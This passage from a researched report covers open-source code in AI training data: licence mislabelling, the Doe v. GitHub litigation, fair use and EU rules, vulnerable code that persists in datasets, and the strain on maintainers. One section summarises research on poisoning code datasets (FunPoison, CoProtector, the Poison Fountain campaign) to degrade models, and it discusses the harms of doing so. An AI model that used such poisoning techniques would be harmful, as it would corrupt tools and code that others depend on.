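Jahanshahi and Mockus consider the most serious risk to be blobs that came from restrictively licensed projects but were labelled permissive. More than three times as many blobs with a permissive label came from projects with no licence. Legally, users have fewer rights to this code than to GPL code, since code without a licence comes with no permission to reuse it. In practice, an author who deliberately chose the GPL is probably more likely to object than one who never thought about licences. The two groups total 11.3 million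 blobs, or 1.9% of the full dataset.

These figures are better read as counts of possible violations, which still need checking. The researchers inferred each file's licence from its project, and they acknowledge that some files have their own terms. Whoever made the earliest public commit may also have copied the file from code that was not open source. Authors can release the same code under two licences, and two programmers can independently write the same very short file, which git then gives the same hash.

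Other errors lead to undercounting. Matching by hash misses edited copies, as it does with vulnerable files. The licence comparison also left out blobs whose project the dataset had recorded correctly, so it couldn't catch a restrictive licence that BigCode's detector had missed for those blobs.

Losing track of a file's origin also hides security fixes. If the GPL project later repairs a memory error in the sorting routine, the repair is in the same history as the licence, and someone who knows only the photo app will find neither. Looking up the file's hash in a collection such as World of Code can recover both, so a developer who checks a dataset for outdated files could check licences with little extra work. Jahanshahi and Mockus did not report how many files were outdated and also had licence problems.

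Removing the 2.9 million restrictively licensed blobs would hardly shrink the dataset, but removing all the code without a licence would shrink it far more. The copied blobs with a misidentified origin alone include 36.9 million from projects with no licence.

### Do models name the right licence?

A model can learn a licence notice that appears next to the code, but BigCode's training format for StarCoder2 had no separate field for the licence. When a model reproduces a function from the middle of a file, nothing in particular leads it to add a notice that appeared hundreds of lines earlier.

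In 2024, Xu, Gao and colleagues used a benchmark called LiCoEval to test whether 14 models gave the correct licence or copyright information when their output closely matched an existing function. They first worked out how close a match has to be before independent creation stops being a reasonable explanation, and called such matches "strikingly similar". Even for the top-performing models, between 0.88% and 2.01% of the output was strikingly similar to existing open-source code. Most models failed to give accurate licence information, especially for copyleft code.

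The benchmark is built from existing functions, so these percentages don't measure how often a programmer with a new task will receive copied code. The models are also more than two years old. But one would expect this result from the way developers prepare training data, and improving a model's programming skills alone wouldn't correct it, because a model can learn to write excellent code without learning who wrote the examples.

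A search tool can supply some of the missing licence information after the model has written the code. GitHub, for instance, lets Copilot users block suggestions that match public code or see the matching repositories and their licences. This works for close copies, but if a photo app released under the MIT licence contains code copied from a GPL project, a tool that finds only the app will report the MIT licence. The tool would have to find the earliest copy to report the GPL.

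Licence information also gets lost when programmers build software on finished models. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) traced 12,180 GitHub repositories that use models from Hugging Face to 3,988 models and 708 training datasets. Of all these repositories, models and datasets, 35.4% had no licence, and 52% of the chains from program to model to dataset contained at least one licence conflict.

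The researchers counted a conflict when an item's licence allowed something that the licence of a model or dataset it depended on did not. An MIT-licensed program that uses an Apache 2.0 model therefore counted as a conflict, because the two licences differ on patents and attribution. Yet such a program can normally keep its own licence if its developer follows the terms of the model's licence. The 52% therefore includes many mismatches that would be easy to resolve or might never cause a dispute. The researchers reported 60 conflicts to developers, who had confirmed 11 and fixed eight of those. One of the affected models had more than 107 million downloads.

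The study also can't detect the problem with the sorting routine, because Wang and colleagues compared the licences that developers had declared for whole programs, models and datasets. If a dataset's declared licence is permissive, a GPL file inside it doesn't appear as a conflict.

### Doe v. GitHub

The main court case about code models began in November 2022, when two anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex. *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight* (Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Morgan, 2024) describes the original complaint. Three more programmers later joined the case. The plaintiffs had published code under licences that require anyone who copies it to include the author's name and the licence terms, and they said Copilot reproduced code without either.

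The programmers relied mainly on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law from 1998, and did not sue for copyright infringement. The section protects copyright management information, such as the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence terms. Nobody may intentionally remove or alter this information, or distribute copies knowing that someone else has removed it, if they know or should know that this will lead to infringement or help to conceal it. A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation, so a tool that routinely violated the section could cost its developer an enormous amount.

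In 2023 the trial judge, Jon Tigar, ruled that the programmers lacked standing to seek damages, because they had not shown that Copilot had reproduced any of their own code. They responded with examples based on the code of three of them. According to Tigar's later order, *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024), they also alleged that Copilot's output was often a verbatim copy but more often a modified one, and that some modified copies differed only in trivial details while others recreated the same algorithm.

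That description weakened the DMCA claims, because Tigar held that section 1202(b) applies only if the copy without the notice is identical to the original. He dismissed the claims for good in June 2024, but on 27 September 2024 he allowed an immediate appeal on this point (Sinatra, 2024, *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*).

The programmers argued that neither the wording nor the purpose of section 1202(b) requires an identical copy. If it did, they said, someone could copy a whole program, delete the author's name, rename one variable and avoid liability. They said they were not asking for a general right to be credited. The Authors Guild and several publishers' associations supported them. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026), a Stanford Law Review note, describes section 1202 as a requirement to copy copyright management information along with the work, originally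 intended to keep internet users aware of the work's terms.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sided with the companies. In a joint brief, EFF and Public Knowledge (2025) argued that Congress had not created a new right of attribution when it passed the DMCA. A rule based on similarity could affect people as well as models, because programmers often write code that resembles somebody else's. CCIA, a technology industry association that also supported the companies, warned in *Doe v. Github* (2026) that such a rule could expose individual users who create or share digital content to liability.

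The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for the companies on 16 September 2026. Judge Eric Miller (2026), who wrote the opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.*, first accepted that the programmers had standing, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. The complaint included examples of "essentially verbatim" copies of their code. At this stage, judges assume that the facts alleged are true and ask whether they would amount to a violation, so the court did not find that Copilot copies code at any particular rate.

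The court decided that Copilot does not remove an author's notice when it outputs code without one. A person who downloads a file, deletes the notice and republishes the file has removed the notice from an existing copy. According to the complaint, however, Copilot predicts the most likely continuation of a prompt from patterns in its training data. The court concluded that the output is a new work that never contained a notice.

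The court held that the programmers had to allege facts showing that the companies had removed or altered the notice, and that a missing notice on similar code was not enough. This reasoning did not depend on a strict rule that the copy be identical, which the companies had called a straw man on appeal. As CCIA acknowledges, close similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice.

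Mullin (2026), writing for the EFF in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the ruling as a win for internet users and programmers, though it is less of a win for programmers who want credit for their code. A function that a model reproduces token for token is a copy in the everyday sense, and its author may care little about when the notice disappeared. But the ruling does not hold that such copies are lawful, and an author could still sue for copyright infringement, which the programmers in this case had not done.

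#### Training data and the remaining claims

Even if Copilot doesn't remove notices when it writes code, the companies may have removed them while preparing the training data. The programmers raised this "input" theory on appeal, but the court refused to consider it because they had forfeited it. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that they had not given the court sufficient notice that they wanted to pursue it. Other programmers can therefore still try the theory.

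To succeed, plaintiffs would need evidence of what a model developer did to the files, which is hard to obtain when the training data is secret. Open datasets could also raise legal questions. BigCode masked names and email addresses to protect privacy, and a masking program might also remove the name in a copyright notice. A court would then have to decide whether the developer knew, or should have known, that removing the name would lead to infringement or conceal it. Plaintiffs would find that difficult to prove if training on the code was lawful anyway.

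The appeal did not cover two claims for breach of contract, which remained in the trial court. One is that all the defendants broke the open-source licences, and the other is that GitHub broke its own terms and policies. The licence claim is arguably closer to the programmers' complaint, because it depends on whether the companies accepted the licence terms and broke them, not on whether someone removed a notice from a copy. OpenAI had argued that the programmers should have brought it as a copyright claim, but Tigar let it proceed.

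The ordinary deadline for asking the Supreme Court to review the DMCA ruling is 15 December 2026, 90 days after the judgment. A petition for rehearing in the Ninth Circuit would postpone this deadline. Meanwhile, the ruling binds federal trial courts in nine western states, including California, where many AI companies are based.

Other defendants began using the ruling at once. On 17 September, Anthropic cited it against music publishers suing over song lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The publishers have also made a claim under section 1202.

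### Is training fair use?

US copyright law permits some copying without a licence as fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, including whether it produces something new; the nature of the original work; how much of the work the defendant copied; and the effect on the market for that work. If training is fair use, a developer doesn't need a licence for it, and a GPL file mislabelled as MIT causes no legal problem at that stage. Otherwise, the developer might have to meet the conditions of every licence in the dataset.

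Even permissive licences require attribution. The MIT licence, which covered some of the code in Doe v. GitHub, requires anyone who copies a substantial part of the code to keep the copyright notice, so filtering out copyleft code doesn't remove all the legal risk. In 2008 a federal appeals court held, in a dispute over free software for model railways, that an author can enforce such conditions through copyright even without charging for the code.

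Two federal judges in California ruled on training in June 2025, both in cases about books. In Bartz v. Anthropic, William Alsup held that training models on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement was approved in July 2026. The paper presents the settlement as a benchmark for training on unlicensed material, which is misleading because Anthropic had already won on training and was settling claims about the pirated copies.

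In the other case, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, largely because the authors offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many other cases. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the 13 authors have asked for permission to appeal, arguing that judges have already reached different conclusions.

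The first federal appeals court to decide whether AI training was fair use ruled against the developer, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which summarise the points of law in a judgment. Ross Intelligence, a now-closed start-up, used material derived from these headnotes to develop a competing search tool. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision that Ross had infringed Thomson Reuters's copyright.

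Mills takes this to mean that training is not fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, Madigan (2026) argues that the reasoning also threatens developers of generative models. But Ross had used a competitor's material to build a rival product, and its tool searched for existing judgments instead of writing new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case. The lawyers it mentions expect others to test the reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

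#### What the rulings mean for code

None of these rulings concerns a model trained on source code, which differs from books and headnotes. Code is functional, and there may be only a few sensible ways to write a short routine. Under a principle called merger, copyright doesn't protect wording that is practically inseparable from the idea it expresses. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court applied this principle wrongly when it held that the headnotes were protected. If other courts take a similarly narrow view of merger, it may become easier to claim copyright in short pieces of code.

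In Google v. Oracle (2021), by contrast, the US Supreme Court held that Google's copying of about 11,500 lines of Java code was fair use, partly because of what those lines did. They declared the names and structure of ready-made functions, which let programmers use commands they already knew. Google had written its own code to carry out most of those functions. The ruling therefore helps model developers less if a model copies the code that carries out the functions.

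The effect on the market could also vary from file to file. Some companies offer a program for free under the GPL and sell a separate licence to customers who don't want to follow the GPL's terms. They could argue that unlicensed training reduces their sales. A programmer who released a small library under the MIT licence would find this harder to argue, having offered it to everyone for free. A developer who doesn't know where a file came from can't tell which case applies.

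Even a ruling that training is fair use wouldn't settle whether a model may reproduce someone's code. The plaintiffs in the Anthropic book case did not allege that the company's models gave users copies of their books, but output is central to the music publishers' case. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a hearing in late October 2026, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained of not getting clear answers about the types of output at issue. The eventual decision may be more relevant to memorised functions than the book rulings are.

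### Europe

European law has no general fair use defence, but the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work, including a computer program, copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the rights holder has reserved this use. For material publicly available online, the reservation should be machine-readable. An open-source licence that never mentions data mining doesn't clearly count as a reservation.

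On 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled that this exception covers copies that a developer makes to prepare and analyse data, but not works that remain in the finished model. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the model's parameters contained the lyrics and that this was itself a form of copying. It also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the copies in the output.

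The same reasoning could apply to a memorised function, if it is original enough for copyright to protect it. Even an MIT licence might not help the model's developer, because the copy in the model would lack the required notice. But the case concerned famous lyrics that the model could reproduce on request. Most functions are much less memorable, and tests of memorisation have found that models reproduce only a small share of them. The judgment came from a court of first instance and was open to appeal when it was issued in November 2025. A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion about an image generator, holding that the model was not an infringing copy because it didn't store the images it was trained on.

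The EU's AI Act adds two duties for providers of general-purpose models, which include the large models used for programming. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting reservations against data mining. They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation rules but not from these two duties.

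Both duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

The summary reveals little about code. Under the Commission's template, providers name large public datasets and list the web domains that supplied the most material. If a company trained on The Stack v2, outsiders could look for a particular project in the dataset's file list. If the company collected the code itself, the summary might only list github.com as a major source. It wouldn't have to list individual repositories or their licences, so the author of the sorting routine still couldn't tell whether the model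 had trained on that routine.

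## What open-source maintainers can do about training on their code

Maintainers usually can't find out which models trained on their code, so they don't know whom to warn when they find a flaw in it. When they fix a library, they can tell its users through a CVE entry and a new release. They have no comparable way to tell model developers that an old version is in the training data, and nobody can patch a trained model the way they would a package.

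### Following one patch

Suppose a small library unpacks zip archives. One function writes the unpacked files to disk without checking their names, so a malicious archive can overwrite files outside the chosen folder (CWE-22). In May 2026 somebody reports this to the maintainer, who adds the missing check, obtains a CVE number and publishes a new release. By then, the old function may have spread to five kinds of places:

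| Where the old function is | Does the warning arrive? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that list the library as a dependency | Yes, through tools such as Dependabot | Updating to the new release |
| Projects that copied the file | Usually not | Replacing the copy |
| Datasets collected before the repair | No | Publishing a corrected dataset |
| Models trained on those datasets | No | Further training, or checks on the output |
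| Programs that those models wrote | No | An analyser or reviewer who spots the flaw |

The Stack v3 could contain the old version, because Hugging Face finished copying repositories in August 2025, nine months before the repair. Hugging Face could publish a corrected dataset, but anyone who had downloaded the original dataset would still have it.

A model's developer who heard about the flaw couldn't simply replace the function in the model, and repeating the whole training would be far too expensive. Fine-tuning on the safe version would cost less, but the model might still produce the flawed version in response to some prompts. The developer will train its next model on newer data, which will include both the repaired release and the outdated copies in other projects.

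The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool with billions of installations, have a milder version of this problem with ordinary software. Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, describes in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* a meeting with a US power infrastructure company that wanted help upgrading an old copy of curl's library in a Windows system folder. A scanner had reported several known vulnerabilities in it. Thousands of Windows applications use the library, and only whoever built that copy can safely replace it, so Stenberg could only advise the company to find out which application used the file. The scanner could identify the library in this case, but if a model rewrites the zip function under another name in somebody's program, no tool will connect it with the CVE.

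A recall would achieve less than this example might suggest, because a model could easily make such a common mistake without having seen this library. Recalling a single file would help most if its code is distinctive and many projects have copied it.

### Who should pass on the warning?

Much of the information for a recall already exists. CVE entries name the affected versions, and many link to the commit that fixed the flaw. Somebody could use a collection such as World of Code to turn that commit into a list of hashes of the outdated files. But nobody has the job of sending such a list to model developers, who have no obligation to use it.

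The maintainer who fixes a vulnerability understands it best and can help with very little effort. Naming the CVE in the commit message and keeping unrelated changes out of that commit makes the vulnerable version easier to identify correctly. Putting the licence and the copyright holder's name in every file also helps, because the notice can stay with a file when someone copies it. curl does this under the REUSE standard. Asking for much more is hard to justify, because maintainers don't know who trained on their code, many are volunteers, and the usual open-source licences provide the software without any warranty.

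GitHub could spread the warning more widely, since it hosts many of the copies as well as the security advisories behind Dependabot. It could publish the hashes of outdated files for any dataset publisher to use. But it can only see copies on its own site, and its terms of service make users responsible for what they post and Copilot users responsible for reviewing and testing the code Copilot writes. Copyright law doesn't put pressure on platforms to do more either. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* reports that in March 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in Cox v. Sony that service providers are not liable for their users' infringement unless they intended to contribute to it, though the ruling doesn't cover security flaws.

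A dataset publisher can compare the hashes with its own list of files and replace outdated files for everyone who downloads the dataset later. BigCode has already released a new version of The Stack v2 to honour opt-outs, so updates are feasible. However, a duty that covered only published datasets would burden teams that are open about their data but not companies that keep theirs secret.

The model's developer has the strongest responsibility, because nobody else can change the model, check all of its output or know everything it trained on. Commercial developers also make money from it. Developers could exclude known vulnerable files from the next training run and, until then, warn users when the model's code closely matches one of them. This would miss rewritten functions, but it is better than leaving the job to a maintainer who has no access to the model. The EU's rules on training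 data don't require this, since they deal with copyright and a public summary of the data.

### Opt-outs and crawler signals

BigCode's opt-out covers the repositories under an author's own account but not copies under other people's accounts. This is a large gap. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that The Stack v2 lists about 61 million files under a project other than the original. If the original author of such a file opts out, the dataset will probably keep it. The dataset's publisher could find identical copies by hash but would still miss edited ones.

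Opting out can increase the share of vulnerable code in a dataset. If the maintainer of the zip library withdraws it, the dataset loses the repaired function but keeps the vulnerable copies in other projects. A maintainer who cares mainly about security may therefore prefer to leave the current version in.

Website owners can also use robots.txt, a text file listing pages that crawlers should stay away from, but crawlers can ignore it. The file applies to an entire site, so a maintainer on GitHub can't set one for a single project, and anyone can copy a repository with git without reading it. Maintainers who run their own servers can block crawlers there, but not on other sites where people have posted copies.

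### GitHub's policy on training

In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train its models on interaction data from users of Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ unless they opted out. Copilot Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. Interaction data includes prompts, suggestions that users accept or modify, code near the cursor, file names and the structure of the repository. GitHub said that programmers had accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several languages after it began training on the interactions of Microsoft employees.

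The opt-out covers only this interaction data. Owners who post their code on GitHub give the company and its affiliates, including Microsoft, permission to train AI models on it, and changing the Copilot setting doesn't withdraw that permission. GitHub doesn't train on the stored contents of private repositories. But if someone uses one of the three affected versions of Copilot in a private repository, the code they send to Copilot can become training data unless they opt out.

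Other companies don't need GitHub's permission to train on public repositories, because GitHub's terms don't restrict lawful access to them. However, if a company with at least 700 million monthly users collects GitHub's public content to train commercial AI, it must give up any right to stop GitHub from collecting the company's public data for the same purpose. This condition helps GitHub get training data but doesn't help the people who wrote the code.

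Leaving GitHub has a limited effect. GitHub's permission to use code ends when the owner removes it, unless another user has forked it. After someone closes an account, GitHub deletes its repositories within 90 days but keeps the forks and anything the person contributed to other projects. Copies also remain in archives and existing datasets. Moving a project can keep later versions off GitHub, as long as nobody else posts them there. Even then, a contributor who edits the project with the free version of Copilot may send parts of it to GitHub.

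### Licence clauses against AI training

Some maintainers would prefer to forbid training in the licence, but the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the Open Source Definition and approves licences under it, doesn't allow this. Under the definition's sixth criterion, a licence must not restrict anyone from using the program in a specific field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. A ban on AI training is the same kind of restriction. A project that adopted one would no longer be open source by that definition, and Linux distributions with similar rules, such as Debian, would probably drop it from their main collections.

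A ban on training may also conflict with the Free Software Foundation's definition of free software, which includes the freedom to study how a program works. In a February 2026 discussion on LWN (2026), a news site about Linux and free software, one reader argued that training a model on a program is a way of studying it, so any ban would violate this freedom. Another reader thought a narrower ban might be possible. But if copyright law doesn't let authors restrict training, they would need a contract that users accept before they get the code, and free software projects have traditionally avoided such contracts.

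*Is it free software?* (2026) is a discussion about Remind, a calendar program. In it, dskoll, apparently the program's author, objected to "copyleft washing", in which someone passes copyleft code through a model and treats the very similar result as free of the original licence. dskoll wanted to express disapproval without making Remind non-free. Such a statement is not binding, but a dataset publisher who wants to respect authors' wishes could look for it. Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2023) recommended that developers state clearly whether others may train on their code.

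A binding licence clause restricting training would also have limited effect. If US courts decide that training on code is fair use, model developers won't need the licence's permission. Owners who post their code on GitHub also give GitHub and Microsoft a separate permission to use it. In the EU, a machine-readable reservation against data mining can have legal force, but it is unclear how this would work alongside a licence that already lets everyone copy the code.

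### Altering code in protest

A more aggressive response is to make published code bad for training. CoProtector, from 2022, was the first system to do this for code datasets. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Train in Vain*, compared it with a new method, FunPoison, which alters code without changing what the programs do. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, in its version with 1.3 billion parameters, on 100,000 Java functions and tested it on 164 programming problems:

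| Fine-tuning data | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Unaltered functions | 38% |
| Functions of which FunPoison had altered 10% | 20% |

A developer who fine-tuned on the altered dataset would therefore have made their model worse. CoProtector had a noticeable effect only when the researchers altered every function, and three of its four types of change left almost no code that would compile. Programs altered with FunPoison still worked. The researchers changed 191 of the 1,908 functions in Apache Commons Lang, a large Java library, and it still passed all 57,764 tests.

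Two filters found 41% and 54% of the altered functions. About 8% of the remaining data was still altered, which implies that the filters also removed a lot of clean code. Models trained on the filtered data were still worse than the original model.

These results are of limited use to an individual maintainer. Ten percent of the full Stack v2 would be about 58 million files, far more than any single project contains. The experiments covered only Java and fine-tuning, so the method's effect in pretraining is unknown. A few hundred documents can be enough to create a backdoor, but code meant to make a model worse at programming in general has to outweigh the effect of all the sound code in the dataset.

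Dataset watermarks are a gentler option. The owner hides a pattern in the code and later tests whether a suspect model has learned it. This could provide evidence of training that a company won't disclose, but it doesn't prevent the training, and the company may have taken the code from somebody else's copy. DeCoMa, one of the two filters, was designed to remove such patterns.

Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, asks website owners to direct AI crawlers to code with deliberate errors, Futurism reported. The campaign's website calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says the aim is to damage it, so authors' rights are not the main concern. Futurism noted that AI companies might easily filter out the material and that it was unclear how many websites would take part.

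Xiao and colleagues defend their method by arguing that many programmers neither expected nor agreed to training on their code, that licences alone don't protect them, and that legal action is often slow, expensive or ineffective. The outcome of Doe v. GitHub lends some support to the last point. They recommend that owners disclose the alteration and offer a clean version to developers who have permission to train. The method then resembles an opt-out that penalises developers who ignore it.

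But poisoning would also harm people who had no part in the decision to train. Users of the model would get more code that doesn't work, and programmers who read the altered source would find it harder to understand. A reviewer may not be able to tell a protest from an attack, which would weaken the trust that lets strangers work on the same project. University teams would probably suffer more than large companies, which can afford better filtering. Xiao and colleagues themselves advise against using FunPoison by default in collaborative open-source projects. Poisoning also wouldn't help with the recall problem, because the old vulnerable versions are already in the datasets.

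### The growing review load

Maintainers have little time to trace old versions of their code, partly because AI has increased their other work. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, who estimated that about one in four submitted code changes were low quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors the estimate was close to a third, and burnout was the maintainers' main concern. These estimates are impressions from a small group, and they combine bad code with AI-written code that may be good.

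About a third of the projects formally allow AI-assisted contributions, and one in ten bans them. The Linux kernel project asks contributors to name the AI tool and model in the commit message. If other projects did the same, dataset publishers could later recognise machine-written code, but about one in five contributors in the survey never mention that they used AI.

Security reports can take much longer to review than ordinary bug reports. curl ended its cash rewards for vulnerability reports on 1 February 2026 after receiving many worthless AI-written ones. It returned to the reporting site HackerOne in March, and by April the worthless reports were no longer a problem, but the total had risen to about double the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*. Some 15% to 16% of the reports described a real vulnerability. In May, in a post quoted by Willison (2026),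 Stenberg wrote that the project was getting more than one report a day. At one a day, curl would confirm about

365 × 0.155 ≈ 57

vulnerabilities a year, close to Stenberg's own April estimate of nearly 50 for 2026. The project would also have to assess some 300 reports that turned out not to be vulnerabilities, though many of these describe ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says each issue takes hours to days to assess, whereas the repair is usually quick. If the average were four hours, seven reports would take 28 hours a week, and nearly 24 of those hours would go to reports that weren't vulnerabilities.

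It is unclear how much curl gained from ending the rewards and how much from better AI tools. Google was still struggling with invalid AI-generated reports in October 2026, when it stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source reward programme. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that they had overwhelmed the reviewers.

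Other projects are also struggling with the volume of security reports. Messages to the security inbox of OpenSSL, an encryption library, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because many researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws.

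In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, argues that maintainers no longer owe every reporter a prompt answer. He says reporters once offered rare knowledge and kept it secret until a fix was ready. Now maintainers and attackers can both find the flaws with AI, and the hard part is deciding which findings are real. curl tested a limited form of this by refusing vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg reports that the maintainers felt much better and that no emergency arose, but that it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. In October, curl planned a release to fix 22 vulnerabilities, one rated high severity.

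Each repair also leaves existing datasets with an old version that has a documented vulnerability. As AI finds more flaws, there will be more files to recall, but dataset publishers will also have more safe versions to replace them with.

### Money and security help

AI companies and other organisations have offered maintainers money and help. The Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from a group of organisations for open-source security, about five times what the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used projects, took in during 2024. Zorz (2026) points out in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that the Linux Foundation itself had an income of $292 million that year, so money is very unevenly distributed.

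OpenAI started a programme called Patch the Planet in June 2026 to help open-source projects deal with bugs, according to *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* (Moon, 2026). That month, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl in some form of cooperation with OpenAI. This produced a list of 22 issues, and the project had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability by 12 June, Stenberg wrote in a weekly email.

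This kind of help can also create work. In the October slides, Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000. Checked reports are therefore more useful to maintainers than raw findings, and good fixes are more useful still. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Google says its CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025.

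Some of the new programmes mainly serve paying customers. IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, for example, focuses on the open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers use. The programmes can improve the current versions of projects, and so the training data for future models, but they don't remove old versions from the datasets that model developers already have.

### What the organisations want

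In March 2026 the Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the GPL, announced that Anthropic's training data apparently included *Free as in Freedom*, a book about FSF founder Richard Stallman to which the FSF holds a copyright. Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* quotes the FSF's call for AI developers to give users the complete training inputs, the model, the training settings and the source code. According to Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money*, the FSF would ask for "user freedom as compensation" if it took part in a lawsuit and a court found a violation. The statement was about a book, but publishing all training inputs would also let maintainers check for their code.

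The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), a charity that supports free software projects, set up a committee in 2022 after GitHub announced Copilot. The committee's joint statement, announced in *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024), describes an ideal AI programming system. In the announcement's footnotes, SFC says that no part of the software should be under a non-free licence and acknowledges that models sometimes repeat training code word for word. SFC has since published practical advice in *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*. When SFC urged projects not to shun contributors who use AI, one critic replied that looking for a middle position at all was wrong.

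The OSI asks for less disclosure than the FSF. Under its 2024 definition of open-source AI, developers must list the public data they used and describe their training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but they don't have to release the data itself. The definition sets conditions for calling a system open source, so it doesn't bind a company that keeps its model closed.

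AI companies generally defend training on public code without each author's permission. Al-Kaswan and Izadi list OpenAI among those who consider such training fair use. GitHub says that better coding tools depend on real-world data from programmers and that its use of interaction data follows established industry practice.

Software Heritage, the archive that supplied the code for The Stack v2, set out its conditions for training models on its code in October 2023. Developers should release the resulting models under an open licence and, where possible, let authors exclude their code before training. They should also identify exactly which files they used, for example by publishing the archive's identifiers. For files, these are based on the same hashes that git uses. With such lists, the maintainer of the zip library could look up the vulnerable version and see which models had been trained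 on it.
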